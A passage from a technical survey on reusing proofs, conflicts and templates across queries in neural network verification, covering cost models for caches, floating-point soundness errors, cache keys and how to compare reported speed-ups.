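The old certificate put a multiplier of 2 on x₁ ≤ 1.2. With the changed weight, it leaves a remainder of 0.03(x₁ + x₂), which is at most 0.072. Adding this to the old sum gives 2.5 ≤ 2.472, which is still a contradiction, so the leaf remains closed. The leaf with the first neuron active and the second inactive has the same remainder and also stays closed. The certificate for the leaf where the first neuron is inactive doesn't use the changed weight, so it still holds, and the verifier has proved the property again without solving a linear program.

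With w = 1.1, the remainder can reach 0.24 and the sum becomes 2.5 ≤ 2.64, so two of the certificates fail and the verifier has to bound their leaves again.

In a deeper network, the verifier must first recompute the neuron bounds and recheck any lemmas, as it does when the input region grows. Repair therefore saves only the time spent finding the multipliers. This saving is worthwhile if the verifier solves a linear program at each leaf, as IVAN's image baseline does. Repair saves little for a verifier based on bound propagation, which can compute a new bound in about the time needed to recheck the old one.

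A verifier can also reuse the margin of an old proof without storing any certificates. Differential verification tools such as ReluDiff bound how far the outputs of two similar networks can differ over an input region. Ugare and colleagues note in the FANC paper that this cannot directly prove that the new network is robust. A verifier can prove robustness by combining the difference bound with an output bound stored from the old proof. In the example, the old proof gives y ≤ 2.4, and raising the weight to 1.03 adds at most 0.072, so the new output is at most 2.472. This requires storing the bound of 2.4, not only the answer UNSAT.

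### Keeping conflicts from a smaller network

Some verifiers change the network themselves by merging neurons into a smaller abstract network that is easier to verify. The abstract network is designed so that a proof for it also holds for the original. If a counterexample on the abstract network doesn't violate the property on the original, the verifier undoes some of the merging and tries again. The literature calls this step refinement, but it changes the network, so it doesn't refine the query in the sense used for conflicts.

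*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) extends this approach by keeping information from branches that the verifier closed on the abstract network. This information can rule out some, but not all, branches of the search on the more detailed network.

Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be y = p + q + r, where

- p = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- q = ReLU(x − 0.7)
- r = ReLU(0.6 − x)

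Outputs of 0.9 or more are unsafe. The largest output is 0.8, at x = 1, so the property holds. The verifier replaces p and q with one neuron, m = ReLU(x − 0.5), with a weight of 2. Because m is at least as large as both p and q, the abstract output 2m + r is never below the real output. A proof that the abstract output stays below 0.9 would therefore prove the original property. But the abstract output at x = 1 is 1, so x = 1 is a false counterexample, and the verifier has to separate p and q again.

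Before that, it may have closed the branch where m and r are both active. There x is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the abstract output is at most 0.2. Suppose the original network had a counterexample x with q and r active. Since m's input is at least as large as q's, m would be active too. The abstract output would be at least as high as the real one, so x would also be a counterexample in the closed branch, which is impossible. Therefore {q active, r active} is a conflict for the original network, and by the same argument so is {p active, r active}.

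The argument doesn't work for inactive phases. The verifier can also close the branch where m is inactive, because the abstract output there is at most 0.6. But that doesn't make {q inactive} a conflict, because at x = 0.6 q is inactive and m is active, so the closed branch doesn't include that input. The verifier can keep only the weaker conflict {p inactive, q inactive}, and only because p and m have the same input here. In general, a merged neuron can be active even when all the neurons it replaced are inactive.

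These neurons push the output towards the unsafe region, so conflicts in which the merged neuron is active carry over to each neuron it replaced. For neurons that push the output away from the unsafe region, the merged neuron's value must be no larger than the values of the neurons it replaces, and conflicts in which it is inactive carry over instead. A conflict that carries over can also include unmerged neurons in either phase, if their inputs are the same in both networks. This all holds only if the input region and property stay the same and the abstract network's output is unsafe whenever the real network's is.

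Quantization and fine-tuning don't normally meet that last condition, because they raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others. After such a change, however small, an old conflict may no longer hold, so the verifier has to prove it again.

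## Predicting whether a cache will save time

A sound cache can still slow verification, because every lookup takes time and only hits save any. Das and colleagues, who have studied this most closely, asked why templates nearly doubled the speed of verification on some networks and reduced it on others. They built a tool that decides before verification starts whether to use templates. Their work covers only templates, but the same trade-off between lookup time and time saved applies to reusing conflicts and search trees.

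### The break-even subsumption rate

Suppose a verifier has r queries about one image, and each of the network's L layers takes time ν per query. Without templates, the total time is rLν. With templates after layer k, the verifier has to:

- build the templates once;
- propagate every query through the first k layers;
- compare every query with the templates;
- propagate the queries that miss through the other L − k layers.

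If the subsumption rate is ρ, the last step takes r(1 − ρ)(L − k)ν. Let c be the time for building and comparing, as a share of the time without templates. Adding the four costs and dividing by rLν gives

time with templates / time without = 1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L.

The speed-up is one divided by this. Templates save time when ρ(L − k)/L exceeds c, so the break-even subsumption rate is cL/(L − k). Fischer and colleagues published an equivalent formula for the speed-up, which Das and colleagues later solved for the break-even rate.

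For a network with 7 layers, a template after layer 3 and an overhead of 10%, each match saves four of the seven layers, so the break-even match rate is 0.1 × 7/4 = 17.5%. If 85% of queries match, verification is 1/(1.1 − 0.486), or about 1.6 times as fast. If none match, it runs at 1/1.1, or 0.91 times the original speed.

Even if every query matched and the templates added no time, the verifier would still have to run the first k layers. The speed-up therefore cannot exceed L/k, which is 2.33 in this example. The table gives the limit for other values of k in a seven-layer network.

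| Template after layer | Break-even rate with 10% overhead | Speed-up if every query matches, with 10% overhead | Limit with no overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 4.12 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 14.0% | 2.59 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 1.89 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 23.3% | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 70.0% | 1.04 | 1.17 |

An overhead of 10% is realistic. The values in the third column are close to the limits that Fischer and colleagues estimated from their timings of a seven-layer network.

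The overhead c comes from building templates and comparing queries with them. If building one template takes as long as λ complete verifications, building m templates adds λm/r. If comparing a query with one template takes time η, comparing it with all m adds ηm/(Lν). Only the building overhead shrinks as the number of queries r grows. A template that takes as long to build as 40 verifications would add 5.5% to the verification time for a family of 729 patch queries, but only 0.05% for a family of 75,000.

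Das and colleagues ran families as large as this, so nearly all of their overhead came from comparing. In the runs where no query matched, fixed templates at the second and third layers reduced the speed to between 0.86 and 0.92 of the original, an overhead of 9% to 16%, or roughly 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds per query.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that all layers take equally long. If they don't, the limit on the speedup is the time for the whole network divided by the time to reach the template. This is probably why templates saved almost nothing on convolutional networks even when most queries matched.

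The formula also assumes that a query that misses takes no longer than one that matches, but measurements by Fischer and colleagues suggest that misses take longer. With a template after the second of seven layers, 85.6% of their MNIST patch queries matched. At 10% overhead, the formula predicts a speed-up of about 2.05, but they measured 1.83. The likely reason is that queries with wide neuron ranges are both more likely to miss and slower to propagate, since DeepZ adds a column to its matrix for every unstable neuron. It is therefore better to time the remaining layers on queries that miss than to use the average for all queries.

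### Why scattered instability defeats a general template

The cost formula can't predict the subsumption rate itself. Das and colleagues relate this to which neurons are unstable in each query.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows the problem. Suppose one query lets x₁ range from −1 to 0 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1.5. The first ReLU's input then lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so that neuron is unstable. The second ReLU's input is at most −0.5, so its output is zero and y is at most 1.5. A second query keeps the same range for x₁ but lets x₂ range from −1.5 to −0.5. Now the second neuron is unstable and the first is inactive, and y is again at most 1.5.

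The verifier can easily prove both queries, since unsafe outputs begin at 2.5. But a box that contains both must let each ReLU output reach 1.5, so it allows y = 3 and can't serve as a template. The verifier would need two templates, which doubles the work of building and comparing them.

In general, a neuron that is unstable in a query must also be unstable in any template that contains the query, so a template that covers many queries has the unstable neurons of all of them. Each unstable neuron makes the relaxation looser, and with enough of them the verifier can no longer prove the template safe.

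Das and colleagues measure how scattered the instability is by the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a threshold fraction p of the queries. At p = 1, a jointly stable neuron is stable in every query.

A steep fall in the jointly stable share as p rises is a warning that a few templates won't cover most queries. For example, a layer might have 100 neurons, with ten unstable in each of ten queries. If the same ten are unstable every time, 90% of neurons are jointly stable at p = 1, and a template for all ten queries needs only ten unstable neurons. If each query has a different ten, every neuron is stable in nine of the ten queries, so the jointly stable share is 100% at p = 0.9 but zero at p = 1. A template for five of the queries then needs 50 unstable neurons, and a template for all ten needs 100.

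### How training, data and layer change the rate

Das and colleagues measured joint stability and subsumption on twelve networks, six for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, each with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons. They used 100 images per network and one template at each layer. In the main experiment, they changed 1 to 30 random pixels, with 1,000 queries per image. Patches and geometric changes gave similar results.

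The networks were trained using six methods. For each dataset, one network had ordinary training and another was trained on adversarial examples found by projected gradient descent (PGD). The other four methods (SABR, TAPS, CURE and a defence against patches) use computed bounds during training so that a verifier can later prove the network robust.

Training with computed bounds generally led to higher subsumption rates. With ordinary or PGD training, few queries matched in the early layers on MNIST, and rates stayed low in every layer on CIFAR-10. Rates still varied among networks trained with bounds. At the second layer on MNIST, about 80% of queries matched on the TAPS network and fewer than 60% on the network trained against patches.

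Rates rose in later layers in all the networks. In most of them, the first layer had scattered instability and very few matches. The exceptions were the MNIST networks trained with SABR and TAPS, where joint stability stayed high and some queries matched even at the first layer.

Reuse is still possible when joint stability at p = 1 is low, because a template does not need to cover every query. On the MNIST network trained with CURE, the jointly stable share fell at the strictest thresholds and one template could not cover the most unusual queries, but 60% to 80% of queries still matched from the second layer onwards.

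High joint stability does not guarantee reuse either. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or PGD training, most neurons in the early layers were jointly stable, but hardly any queries matched. A neuron can be active in two queries and still take different values in each. If the template allows 0.5 to 0.9 and the neuron ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 in the query, the neuron is stable in both, but the query does not match the template.

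A match also requires every neuron's range to fit. If each of 200 ranges independently had a 99% chance of fitting, about 13% of queries would match. Joint stability can help explain why templates fail, but a developer deciding whether to use them should count matches directly.

### Profiling with 200 queries

The tool that Das and colleagues built, FastCert, counts matches. Before verifying an image, it does the following:

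1. It rules out layers where the break-even rate would be above 100%.
2. At each remaining layer, it builds sets of one, two and four templates.
3. It propagates 200 sample queries to that layer and counts how many match each set.
4. It keeps a layer and a set of templates only if the match rate reaches the break-even rate.
5. If nothing passes, it verifies the image without templates.

To choose the sample size, Das and colleagues tried samples of 10 to 600 queries and repeated each trial ten times. The estimates varied a lot up to about 150 queries and stabilized at around 200. In a few cases, such as the first layer of one MNIST network with two templates, the match rate was so close to break-even that even 600 queries were not enough to tell whether the cache would save time.

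Cases close to the break-even rate matter little. In the seven-layer example, where that rate is 17.5%, a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points near break-even. If the true rate is 5 points above or below break-even, the gain or loss is only about 3%.

The choice of queries matters more than their number. The trials changed 5 to 20 random pixels per query, while the programs that generated the real workload may change 100 or more. A sample of easier queries would overestimate the match rate, so a developer should draw the sample from the real workload.

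### Results over 48 configurations

The main evaluation tested FastCert on 48 combinations of twelve networks, two verifiers (DeepZ and one that uses only boxes) and two programs, Calzone and CoverD, which generate queries about attacks on a few pixels. FastCert was faster than fixed templates in 46 configurations, tied in one and was slightly slower in one, the last two both on the convolutional MNIST network. Its average speed-up over fixed templates was a factor of 1.13 across all 48, and its largest speed-up over no reuse was a factor of 2.10.

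Speed-ups were usually much smaller than in that best case. Half of the configurations had speed-ups below 1.09 over no reuse, and 22 ran at between 0.96 and 1.05 times the original speed. Of the 20 with speed-ups of at least 1.2, 16 used fully connected networks trained against patches.

Some networks seemed unable to benefit from caching only because the templates were in the wrong place. On the MNIST network with PGD training, fixed templates matched almost nothing and slowed DeepZ to 0.91 times its original speed on Calzone's queries. FastCert's choice of layers and templates raised the speed to 1.17 times the original.

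Das and colleagues report that FastCert cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6% where templates could not help. The first average covers the 19 configurations in which fixed templates were slower than no reuse, and the second covers only the 7 in which FastCert was slower. In those 7, FastCert reduced the average slowdown from about 11.7% to 1.6%. Over all 19, it was on average about 2% faster than no reuse.

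The published match rates need converting to shares of all queries before use in the cost formula. On the MNIST network trained with CURE, DeepZ proved 44.5% of Calzone's queries, yet the listed subsumption rate is 85.3%. Every match is a proof, so this rate is probably a share of the proved queries, or about 38% of all queries. By the same reasoning, the 87% match rate in the best fixed-template result would be about 77% of all queries.

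Even a converted match rate is of little use for predicting the speed-up unless we also know the layer where the matches happen. With FastCert, about 82% of all queries matched on the MNIST network with PGD training, and the speed-up was 1.17×. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against patches, the speed-up was 1.80×, although slightly fewer queries matched (about 78%).

### Improving the choice of templates

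FastCert selects the set of templates with the highest match rate at each layer, which may not be the fastest set. In the seven-layer example, suppose one template after layer 3 has 10% overhead and matches 85% of queries, while four templates have 40% overhead and match 88%. The four templates exceed their break-even match rate of 70%, but their speed-up is only 1.11, compared with 1.63 for the single template. Selecting the set with the highest predicted speed-up would avoid this problem.

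FastCert also evaluates each layer as if it were the only one with templates. Suppose 60% of queries match at layer 2 and 65% would match at layer 3. Layer 3 easily passes the test, but if its matches include all those from layer 2, it adds only 5 percentage points. Those extra matches save 2.9% of the original time. If a lookup takes 10% of a query's time, checking the 40% of queries that missed at layer 2 takes 4%, so adding templates at layer 3 wastes time. Counting only the matches that earlier layers missed avoids this error.

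Profiling must also take little time compared with verifying the family of queries. A 1.6% slowdown over 75,000 queries adds as much time as 1,200 ordinary queries. If profiling took that long for a family of 729 patch queries, it would take longer than verifying the whole family. For small families, a developer should choose the settings once from a sample of images and use them for all the others.

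The speed-ups apply only to the incomplete verifier. Calzone and CoverD normally pass the hardest queries to a complete solver, which Das and colleagues left out to isolate the effect of templates. If that solver took half the total time, a speed-up of 2.10 on the other half would make the whole run only 1.35 times as fast.

### The same accounting for conflicts

Any cache has a hit rate h, an amount of work saved per hit w, a cost per lookup c and a total cost of recording R. Over n lookups, it saves time if

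n(hw − c) > R.

The table shows what these quantities mean for each kind of cache.

| | Templates | Conflicts | Stored leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | A query fits inside a template | A clause closes a node or fixes a phase | A stored leaf closes without further splits |
| Work saved | The remaining layers | The part of the tree that the verifier skips | The bounding steps above the leaves |
| Cost of a lookup | Comparing the ranges of the neurons | One call to the SAT solver per open node | Bounding every stored leaf |
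| Cost of recording | Building and proving the template | Storing the conflict and checking for duplicates | Saving the leaves |

The following estimates for conflicts and leaves are calculated, not measured. Suppose a search has 1,000 open nodes and each call to the SAT solver takes 1 millisecond, so the lookups take 1 second in total. If the verifier solves linear programs and needs 50 milliseconds to bound a node, the conflicts have to save 20 bounding steps to make up for the lookup time. A verifier that bounds nodes in large batches on a graphics processor might average 0.1 milliseconds per node, so the conflicts would have to save 10,000 steps. A gain measured on Marabou may therefore disappear on a faster verifier.

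The order of the checks also affects w. Elsaleh and colleagues' procedure computes bounds at each node before it calls the SAT solver, so a hit never saves the bounding step at that node. Calling the SAT solver first would sometimes save that step too. A second call after the bounds might still be useful, because the bounds can fix phases that the solver hasn't yet been given.

In the radius search, the cached version saved about 10 seconds per propagation, counting both closed nodes and fixed phases. This figure may overstate w because the cached version also kept the network in memory.

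Recording conflicts takes time even if no later query uses them. Before storing a conflict, the verifier checks whether the pool for that query already contains a subset of it. Without an index, this takes about 5,000 comparisons in total for 100 conflicts and about 500 billion for a million. In a radius search, the verifier can delete a query's conflicts as soon as that query returns UNSAT, because no later query can inherit them.

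Certificates take longer to record. Isac and colleagues compared Marabou's own proof-producing version with one that also writes proofs in the Alethe format. Writing the Alethe proofs raised the average time by a factor of 1.18 to 1.6 on UNSAT queries and 1.02 to 2 on SAT queries. To make up for the added time on an UNSAT query, a proof that helps one later query of similar length must save 18% to 60% of that query's time. If it helps ten later queries, it needs to save only about 2% to 6% of each. A cache that keeps the certificate's multipliers in memory without writing a proof file should add less time.

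The mix of SAT and UNSAT answers also matters, because clause learning helps UNSAT queries more. PICID's lowest average speed-ups on any benchmark were 2.3 for UNSAT queries and 0.66 for SAT queries. If a workload originally spent half its time on each kind of query, these figures would give an overall speed-up of only 1.03.

### The same accounting for search trees

For search trees, Ugare and colleagues derive a cost formula that counts bounding steps. Ignoring the time needed to choose splits, restarting from a stored tree takes

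number of stored leaves + number of new nodes

bounding steps, while a fresh search takes one step for every node in its tree. Reuse saves time if the first total is smaller.

If a fresh search would build exactly the stored tree, reusing that tree gives a speed-up of just under 2. De Palma and colleagues came close to this on small networks. Larger gains are possible if the fresh search would build a bigger tree than the stored one, or if nodes near the root take longer to bound. When Ugare and colleagues reused trees without removing any splits, the speed-up ranged from 0.75 to 2.51.

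If the restart needs no new splits, the stored tree can have almost twice as many nodes as the fresh one before reuse takes longer. But if a fresh search needs 11 nodes and the cached tree has 101, the restart has to bound 51 leaves, which takes more than four times as many steps as the fresh search.

The size of the fresh tree isn't known in advance, but a cache can estimate it by occasionally running a query from scratch. It can then discard stored trees with more leaves than the typical fresh search has nodes.

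### A pilot run

The following procedure measures the quantities that decide whether a cache is worthwhile.

1. Choose a sample from the real workload. For templates, take about 200 random queries per image, not the first 200 patch positions. For conflicts and trees, take whole families in their original order, because later queries depend on what earlier ones stored.
2. Include hard queries. Most of IVAN's gain came from a few queries with large trees, so a sample of easy ones would give the wrong answer for a complete verifier.
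3. Run the sample without a cache. Record the time and answer for each query, the time taken to reach each layer, and the number of nodes in each search tree.
4. Run it again with lookups switched on, but let the verifier continue after every hit as if it had missed. The time it spends on work that the hit would have skipped is w. For a fixed phase, this means also searching the branch that the clause rules out.
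5. For stored trees, run the sample from the stored leaves and compare the number of bounding steps with step 3.
6. Add up the savings and subtract the time for lookups, building and recording. Include families where the cache had nothing to reuse, as happened with most images in the explanation experiment of Elsaleh and colleagues. Otherwise the pilot will overestimate the overall gain.
7. Repeat the calculation for each layer, number of templates or limit on stored leaves, and choose the setting with the largest net saving.

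For an incomplete verifier that takes 4 to 12 milliseconds per query, one pass through 200 queries takes less than three seconds. For a complete verifier, the pilot may take hours, so it is worth running only before a long campaign. The answers from step 3 count towards the real workload, so only the other steps are extra work.

The developer can stop the pilot early if templates are clearly failing. In the seven-layer example, if the true match rate were the break-even 17.5%, there would be only a 2% chance of 20 misses in a row. After 20 straight misses, the developer can reject that layer and move on to the next.

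The cache should stay off if the pilot predicts a saving of less than about 3%, which is within the margin of error for 200 queries. If the cache is on, the verifier should keep a running total of the estimated time saved minus the overhead, and switch the cache off once the net loss reaches a fixed limit, such as 1% of the expected time for the whole workload. With a 10% overhead and no hits, this would happen a tenth of the way through. The developer should run the pilot again after retraining the network or changing the type of query, since either can change the match rate enough to reverse the prediction.

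## Checking that reused results are correct and that the speed-up is real

A pilot run measures how much time a cache saves, so the correctness of its answers needs a separate check. Rounding errors and incomplete cache keys can make a cache return false answers, and it may keep returning them for every later query. Published speed-ups also need checking, because the choice of baseline and the treatment of timeouts can change the figure severalfold.

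### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent only even integers just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

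The same sum can make a verifier accept a false bound. Suppose the network is y = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, with x between 0 and 1, and outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so x = 1 is a counterexample. A verifier that works in single precision rounds the neuron's upper bound from 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, concludes that y is at most 0, and returns UNSAT. A verifier that rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down would use 16,777,218 instead and get y ≤ 2, which is loose but true.

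The network's own arithmetic also rounds. If a device runs this network in single precision, the output for x = 1 is 0, so UNSAT is correct for that device and wrong for one that uses double precision. The order of operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in either format. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the sums, and these misled every verifier they tested. They also cite 2021 work in which Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the integer programming solver inside a verifier.

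*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) documents false certificates from a program that computes in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. The program has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. Murray took an MNIST classifier, added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the real network makes large rounding errors. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or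 7.9% of the total.

On the original networks, the same search found no false certificates at the usual radii, and Murray could produce them only at radii of about two millionths or less. Rounding is therefore a small risk for a normally trained network but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

### How one false conflict spreads

To see how one rounding error can affect later queries, take the two-neuron network with a weight of 1.1 on the first ReLU's output. Its largest output is 2.2e, so the true safe radius is about 1.136. Suppose that at e = 1.5 a rounding error makes the verifier close the branch where the first neuron is active, and it stores the false conflict {first active}. It then finds a counterexample in the other branch and correctly answers SAT. A binary search continues as follows:

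| Radius | Correct answer | Answer with the false conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | SAT | SAT |
| 1.125 | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| 1.1875 | SAT | UNSAT |
| 1.21875 | SAT | UNSAT |

From 1.1875 onwards, every counterexample needs the first neuron to be active, and the inherited clause rules that out. The search ends near 1.25 and reports a safe radius that is 10% too large. A test that started at the query where the error occurred and compared only the first three answers would have stopped before the damage became obvious.

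In the design of Elsaleh and colleagues, a propagation from a false conflict can also make the verifier close another branch and store a second false conflict under the new query. Deleting the first conflict would leave the second in the pool. A cache should therefore record which stored facts each new fact relied on, so that it can delete a false fact along with every fact that relied on it.

### What the cache key must cover

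A cache key is the information that determines whether a stored result applies to a new query. Some parts of the key must match exactly, which the cache can test by comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data). The input and output regions need a containment test instead.

| Part of the key | Comparison | Possible error if the key omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and layers | Exact match | A retrained network inherits old conflicts |
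| Input region | New region inside the old one | Conflicts from one half of a region reach the other half |
| Unsafe output region | New region inside the old one | Bounds tightened for one property affect another |
| Preprocessing | Exact match | "Neuron 7" refers to a different neuron |
| Arithmetic and solver version | Exact match | A single-precision result applies to a double-precision network |

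The cache key has to distinguish strict from non-strict inequalities. In the original two-neuron network at e = 1.25, the largest output is exactly 2.5, so the query y ≥ 2.5 is SAT and y > 2.5 is UNSAT. Small differences in region limits also matter. Single-precision 0.1 is slightly larger than double-precision 0.1, so a region that ends at the first does not fit inside one that ends at the second. If the cache has to round, it should round stored regions inwards and new ones outwards.

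Hashing the specification file is a poor substitute for comparing the constraints in it, because two different files can express the same property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every benchmark in the main track came in two versions of the specification language. Tools also differed slightly in the syntax they accepted under the older version, which had no formal grammar.

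Conflicts also can't be safely reused just because two networks compute the same function. One of the competition's benchmarks uses ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. An UNSAT answer for the original network also holds for the rewritten one, but a conflict may not, because it refers to particular neurons. The network file also doesn't describe everything about the deployed program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common file formats hide floating-point types and numerical optimisations.

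### Rechecking entries when the cache loads them

Every floating-point number is an integer times a power of two, so a checker can convert a Farkas certificate to exact fractions and redo its arithmetic without rounding. The solver's multipliers will seldom make the variable terms cancel exactly, but the checker can bound the leftover terms. For example, suppose the solver returned a multiplier of 2.000001 instead of 2 at e = 1.2, for the leaf where both neurons are active. Bounding the leftover term with x₁ ≥ −1.2 gives 2.5 ≤ 2.4000024, which is still a contradiction. If the exact sum is not a contradiction, the cache should treat the conflict only as a hint.

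Isac and colleagues (2022) found that producing certificates added 5.7% to verification time on average for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query. A cache can reduce checking time further by rechecking a conflict only when it first closes a node or fixes a phase, since many conflicts never do either.

For a SAT answer, the cache should rerun the stored counterexample on the target hardware. In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues describe counterexamples that were unsafe on one machine and safe on another. When the organisers tried accepting counterexamples that missed the unsafe region by up to one millionth, the tool CORA's incorrect results rose from 2 to 20, because more of its UNSAT answers now had an accepted counterexample.

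Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs a tolerance of up to 0.0001 on the output earns full points but does not count as evidence against another tool's UNSAT answer. A cache could follow the same rule and mark such an entry as unsettled.

### Comparing cached answers with fresh runs

A certificate check won't find errors in the cache key or the code around the solver. The verifier can look for these by rerunning a random sample of cached queries from scratch. If 300 reruns produce no disagreement, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. In a workload of 75,000 cached answers, up to 750 could still be wrong. Sampling is therefore useful for finding systematic bugs but is likely to miss rare rounding errors. The reruns should use a different solver or higher precision, or they may repeat the same mistake.

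Testing against known counterexamples takes less computation. Before storing a conflict, the verifier can run the network on every counterexample it has found for that query or its refinements, and reject the conflict if any of them has the phases that the conflict rules out. It can also check whether a known counterexample lies in the region covered by a cached UNSAT answer.

Two competition benchmarks have known answers by design. SAT ReLU encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable Boolean formulas as networks. SoundnessBench includes planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT eight times and α,β-CROWN once on SoundnessBench, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. A developer could test a cache on a family of queries made by shrinking the region around a planted counterexample. The verifier must return SAT for every query whose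 region still contains the counterexample.

### What a proof checker leaves uncovered

An independent proof checker protects against bugs in the solver. Carcara, which accepted nearly all of PICID's proofs, uses exact arithmetic and has much less code than PICID. But no one has formally verified Carcara, and PICID's proofs leave out preprocessing. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for neural network proofs, and it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use.

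Caching can also leave a gap in the proof. If the proof treats inherited conflicts as assumptions, checking it shows only that the answer follows from those assumptions. A complete proof would also include a proof of each inherited conflict and a check that the new query refines the old one.

The checker also models the network without rounding, so it would not have caught Murray's false certificates. Murray calculates the most that rounding can change the network's output anywhere in the region, and requires a margin larger than that. In the two-neuron network at e = 1.2, a proof of y ≤ 2.4 leaves a margin of 0.1 below the unsafe threshold. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.01, the proof also covers the deployed network. Murray's check takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted. Storing the margin in the cache with the UNSAT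 answer could allow the same test later.

### Choosing a baseline

Most papers on reuse compare a solver with and without a cache. This is the right way to measure the cache's effect, but it doesn't show whether anyone should use that solver with the cache. If a cache reduces one solver's time from 84 seconds to 44, another solver that takes 20 seconds without a cache is still more than twice as fast.

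On 180 aircraft collision-avoidance queries, clause learning helped PICID prove 95 UNSAT, compared with 82 for Marabou. The 2026 competition used those 180 queries and six others, with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186, 139 of which were UNSAT. They ran on graphics processors and did not have to produce proofs, so the comparison provides little evidence about clause learning itself. But someone who needs only an answer would do better with one of these tools. Marabou did not enter the competition in 2025 or 2026.

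A baseline should also keep the program running between queries if the cached version does. α,β-CROWN takes 5.6 seconds to start, so 100 queries that each need 1.7 seconds of solving would take 730 seconds if the program restarted for each one. A single running process would take about 176 seconds, which is 4.2 times faster without reusing any results.

Stopping runs early is another useful baseline for workloads with many timeouts. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained a classifier to predict which runs would time out and stopped those runs early. They solved a similar number of queries and reduced total running time by 64% on average, a speed-up of about 2.8 times.

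### How solvers without a cache compare

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries. The table covers the top four tools and two others useful for judging reuse. "Penalties" counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | UNSAT | Penalties | Reuse described by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 | Cuts and clipping within a run |
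| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 | None |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 | Conflict clauses within a run |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 | None |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 | Samples and output bounds kept between runs |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT already reuse work within a run, so a gain from adding conflicts to Marabou may partly duplicate what they do. Vibecheck came a close second, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. A strong baseline is therefore no longer difficult to obtain.

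SuperSimple, which combines a standard attack with bound propagation and never splits a query, solved 46% of the benchmark queries. Queries solved without splitting produce no search tree or conflicts to reuse, so a paper that tests a cache on similar benchmarks should report results on the harder queries separately.

SobolBox is the only tool in the table that keeps results between runs. Its UNSAT answers are not proofs, because it estimates the range of the outputs by sampling and optimisation. The estimate can miss an unsafe value, and caching it would then preserve the mistake.

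Correctness also affected the ranking, since an incorrect result loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10. Without its penalties on two benchmarks, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth. But the organisers can penalise a false UNSAT only if someone finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a tool called ACT answered UNSAT for all 200 queries and received the full score, as would any program that always answered UNSAT. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the queries. The benchmark's designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

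The competition still runs each query separately, so it doesn't measure reuse across queries, but Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future years.

### One set of runs, several speed-ups

Suppose a paper tests six queries with a limit of 600 seconds.

| Query | Seconds without cache | Seconds with cache | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
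| 3 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 320 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | Timeout | 300 | At least 2 |
| 6 | Timeout | Timeout | Unknown |

The paper could report any of these figures:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Average time over the queries that each version solved | 1.24 |
| Total time, with timeouts counted as 600 seconds | 1.61 |
| Geometric mean over queries 1 to 4 | 1.68 |
| Arithmetic mean over queries 1 to 4 | 2.88 |
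| Total time for queries 1 to 4 | 5.03 |
| Total time for queries 3 and 4 only | 6.00 |

The first method makes the cache look worse for solving query 5, because that adds a slow query to its average. The last method excludes the queries where the cache didn't help. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded queries with nothing to reuse from two of their experiments, which is reasonable for studying the mechanism but not for predicting how long a whole workload will take.

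Total time is the best guide to how long a workload will take, but it depends on the time limit. If query 5 takes 1,200 seconds without the cache and query 6 never finishes, raising the limit to an hour reduces the speed-up in total time from 1.61 to 1.30.

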